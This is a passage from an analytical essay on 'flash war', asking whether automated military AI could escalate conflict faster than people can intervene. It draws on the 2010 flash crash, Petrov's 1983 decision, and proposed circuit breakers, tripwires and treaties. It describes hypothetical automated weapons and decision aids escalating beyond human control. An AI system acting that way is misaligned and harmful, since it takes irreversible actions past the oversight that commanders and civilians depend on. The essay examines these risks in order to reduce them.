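In Defense One's 2015 example, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's computers, and A's defences do the same in return. As the attacks increase, they cross preset thresholds that allow each system to retaliate against more networks. The essay notes that such "hacking back" was not American policy and was technically very hard.

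People who want more automation enthusiastically support the first premise. Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, used "hyperwar" to mean conflict so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop" and leave people little control over most decisions. In this view, a small force of AI-controlled drones could outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one, because an enemy with a slower OODA loop could not respond in time. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, gives the example of software that divides a battlefield into thousands of cells, calculates the balance of forces in each, and keeps redirecting units to where they have the greatest advantage, all faster than any staff could. Husain takes this as a reason to hurry, while much the same prospect makes Scharre cautious. Work sat on an advisory board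 for the government business of Husain's company.

Husain's evidence for a collapsing loop is thin. He relies on the simulated dogfights of 2020, his own company's projects and a long list of new drones. Many of those drones had human pilots, and he himself describes people steering Turkish TB2s from hundreds of miles away during strikes. The list does show that cheap drones were spreading quickly, but a remote pilot takes about as long to make a decision as anyone else. He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

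Even so, the incentive in the first premise is real. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that if rivals let machines decide, and their decisions are "bad but they're faster", it is hard to say how the United States should respond. Work had asked much the same question. But the incentive is probably weaker in war than in trading. A program that reaches a mispriced share a microsecond before its rivals takes the entire profit, while an army that decides a minute sooner may still have to wait for fuel. The American campaign in Iran settled at a pace far slower than Maven could supposedly handle.

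The second premise, that systems interact unpredictably, is the best supported. Trading firms do not show each other their programs, and armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Work thought the Pentagon's slow testing was part of the answer, which should convince officials that machines will do what they expect "reliably and repeatedly". Such testing might have caught Knight's error, but it cannot include an enemy's secret software. In the same speech, Work predicted that surprise would be "endemic", because some of the other side's advances would become visible only in battle. Making a system more predictable to its owner may also help an enemy predict and exploit it.

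### How fast a mistake can grow

The third premise holds only if each response is large enough to provoke a bigger one and the responses come too quickly for people to keep up.

The booksellers' arithmetic gives a simple way to think about size. If side A always answers an attack with one *a* times as large, and side B with one *b* times as large, then:

growth in each round = *a* × *b*

The exchange grows if the product of the two sides' response ratios is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If each side adds 20 percent, the attacks grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, each round, and after ten rounds they are about 38 times as large as at the start. If A answers with only half of what it received while B still adds 20 percent, the factor is 0.6, and after ten rounds less than 1 percent is left. Real attacks cannot be measured by a single number, and a government may consider a small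 attack on a power station worse than a large one on a website. But the calculation shows that automation does not cause escalation by itself. Escalation occurs when people choose rules that answer an attack with a larger one, or fail to notice that the rules combine to have that effect.

The speed depends on what each side is using. The table gives the time to cover 100 kilometres at plausible speeds.

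| What is moving | Time to cover 100 km |
|---|---|
| Data in a cable | Under a thousandth of a second |
| A missile at 1,500 metres a second | 67 seconds |
| An aircraft at 250 metres a second | Just under 7 minutes |
| A tank column at 20 km an hour | 5 hours |

A cyber exchange can therefore run at roughly market speed once both sides have found a way into each other's networks, though that may take months. In a ground war, orders may travel instantly, but tanks take hours to arrive, which gives someone time to notice a mistake and call them back. Most tanks also need crews who agree to move.

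Air defence lies in between. A faulty battery could repeat Knight's failure, firing at one friendly aircraft after another because each fits the same mistaken definition. Scharre fears that many weapons with the same software would do so at once. But a battery can fire only the missiles it has loaded. With 16 missiles and one launch every five seconds, it would be empty after 75 seconds, whereas Knight's program could have continued until the firm ran out of credit. Interceptors also do not normally attack the other side's territory. A two-sided spiral would require the enemy to have weapons that struck automatically after it lost an aircraft, and most commanders would want to decide on such a strike themselves.

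*AI and Autonomy in War*, published in 2018 by the American research organisation CNA, objected more broadly that common fears about AI weapons ignore how armed forces use them, as one part of a larger process with people at many points. CNA judged the risk behind these fears to be low, but it measured that risk in outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, so its judgement applies less to escalation between states. Software like Maven also speeds up the larger process that reassures CNA.

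James Johnson, then at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that an army can keep the effects of automation small by restricting it to small decisions. His *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. A system is tightly coupled if a failure in one part quickly spreads to the next, as in the E-Mini market, and complex if nobody can foresee all the ways its parts affect each other. A complex system needs people on the spot who can deal with surprises, while a tightly coupled one needs a central authority that can act at once, so a system that is both needs two incompatible kinds of management. An officer at a battery may know that one radar track looks wrong without knowing what it could start elsewhere, while headquarters may know what it could start without knowing that it looks wrong. Johnson's argument is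 theoretical, but the flash crash fits it well, because each firm's decision to sell or to stop trading was sensible for that firm.

### Slower versions with people in them

Some flash war stories do not depend on autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined American and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. In their story, historians are confident that neither side had used fully autonomous weapons. The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it describes a path to war that a ban on these weapons would leave open.

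Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe such a path in more detail. Software warns a commander that Russian tanks are entering the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. He has only minutes, too little time to verify the warning or consult the existing plans, so he chooses from the list. If the software is designed to win the coming battle, it may rank an escalating move first because it does not account for the wider war that could follow. An officer in the same position on the other side then receives a warning about that move. They write that human approval at each step "may only delay rather than prevent" escalation. People did not calm the market in 2010 either, since investors who sold in alarm added to the fall.

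Stanislav Petrov's decision is the opposite case. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack. But he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Both Scharre and Defense One use his decision to show what a person can add. It is unclear what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack, and therefore whether he prevented a war.

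Petrov used his knowledge of how a country would sensibly begin a nuclear war, which was not built into the warning system. Saying he was "in the loop" describes his contribution less well, because the captain of the *Vincennes* was in the loop too. Petrov also had minutes to decide. No trader could have done the same in the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, and an officer who sees only a list of recommended responses may lack both the time and the outside knowledge.

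Wargames could help show whether human-machine teaming makes accidental war more likely, but in the one Work described to Axios, the measure, by his account, was who came out ahead. Less experienced officers with AI did better than veterans without it, which supports teaming, but a team could win more often and still start more wars by accident. Brown and his co-authors ask the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test ways of stopping it. Their essay contains no results from such tests, so its account of how AI would behave in a crisis remains a prediction.

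### Stopping without a referee

Markets have regulators with authority over all traders. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. These did not trigger in 2010, so regulators added halts for individual shares. The halts, known as circuit breakers, limit crashes but do not prevent them. Scharre writes that a few trip on an average day and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. They also suit some crashes better than others. A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

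In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He is right, and two other differences between markets and war make the fourth premise stronger than he suggests. When a price falls too far, buyers step in and push it back up, so a short pause lets the market correct itself. War has no comparable force that restores peace after a radar is destroyed. Nobody can undo a missile strike, either, as exchanges could cancel the worst trades on the evening of the 2010 flash crash.

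The claim that neither side would dare to stop first is weaker. Defense One compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If A ends its counter-attacks while B continues, A is exposed. But a country that stops hacking back can still defend itself by blocking the intruder or disconnecting a network. Arithmetically, one side can stop the escalation alone if it responds with sufficiently less than it receives. It will suffer some damage in doing so, and whether its leaders accept that will depend on how much they have already lost.

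### Circuit breakers for weapons

The simplest substitute is a limit built into each side's own systems. In 2017, Robert Work described a missile that carries a list of five permitted targets in order of priority. If it cannot find them, it dives into the sea or destroys itself rather than choose another target. A commander could also limit the area a weapon covers, how long it operates or how many shots it fires before a person has to renew permission. Knight Capital's experience suggests that such a limit should stop the weapon automatically, because people may not read an emailed warning.

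The great advantage of these limits is that no enemy has to agree to them. Their main drawback is in defence. If a battery must stop after six shots and ask for permission, an attacker can send six cheap decoys first. A firm limit therefore suits retaliation and attacks better than defence against incoming missiles, where stopping may be a more dangerous mistake than continuing to fire.

Arms control experts have proposed automated "tripwires" that would prevent a command system from making an escalatory move without human approval. They also wanted people to keep control of every decision about nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the National Security Commission on AI, with Work as vice chairman, adopted these ideas in some form. A tripwire depends on how its programmers define an escalatory move, and they have to do so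 beforehand, even though jamming a radar may be routine one week and look like the start of an invasion the next.

A hotline works at human speed, so it could not have interrupted anything as fast as the trading of 2010. Scharre also points out that leaders may not believe what they hear. The Soviet Union could have called Washington in 1983 to ask whether the missiles were real, but an American government that had launched them would have denied it, so the Soviets would have learned very little from a denial. A hotline is more useful for messages that the other side can check. "That drone has malfunctioned, and we are turning it round" is believable if the listener then sees the drone turn round on radar. Such messages could help in the minutes and hours after an accident, when leaders are deciding whether to respond.

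Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose the most ambitious substitute, an international treaty that would put a circuit breaker in every military AI system. It would rely on a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept working so that commanders could see what was happening.

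The proposal has the right aim but assumes much that does not yet exist. Somebody would have to measure escalation during a battle while both sides hid their forces and disputed the facts. An aggressor could seize an island while staying just below the threshold for a pause, then benefit from a later pause that left its troops there. The three accept that defenders might suffer "short-term tactical defeats", and suggest that better measures could account for subtle aggression. They cite the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but software is harder to inspect than drums of a chemical because an army could change it an hour after the inspectors left. Husain similarly argues against bans in general because AI is not an object anyone can easily detect or monitor.

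Smaller agreements require less trust. The arms control experts wanted Washington to discuss automated command systems with Moscow and Beijing. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later ran the experiment with West Point cadets, published a report on confidence-building measures for military AI in early 2021, as Scharre mentioned at a CNAS panel (2021). Two navies might agree, for example, that an uncrewed vessel will keep a certain distance from crewed ships and broadcast a signal that nobody is aboard. Each could see whether the other was complying without inspecting any code. Such a rule would prevent some of the accidents that could start a flash war, though it would not stop one that had already begun. A captain who met an unfamiliar vessel would also know how it was likely to behave.
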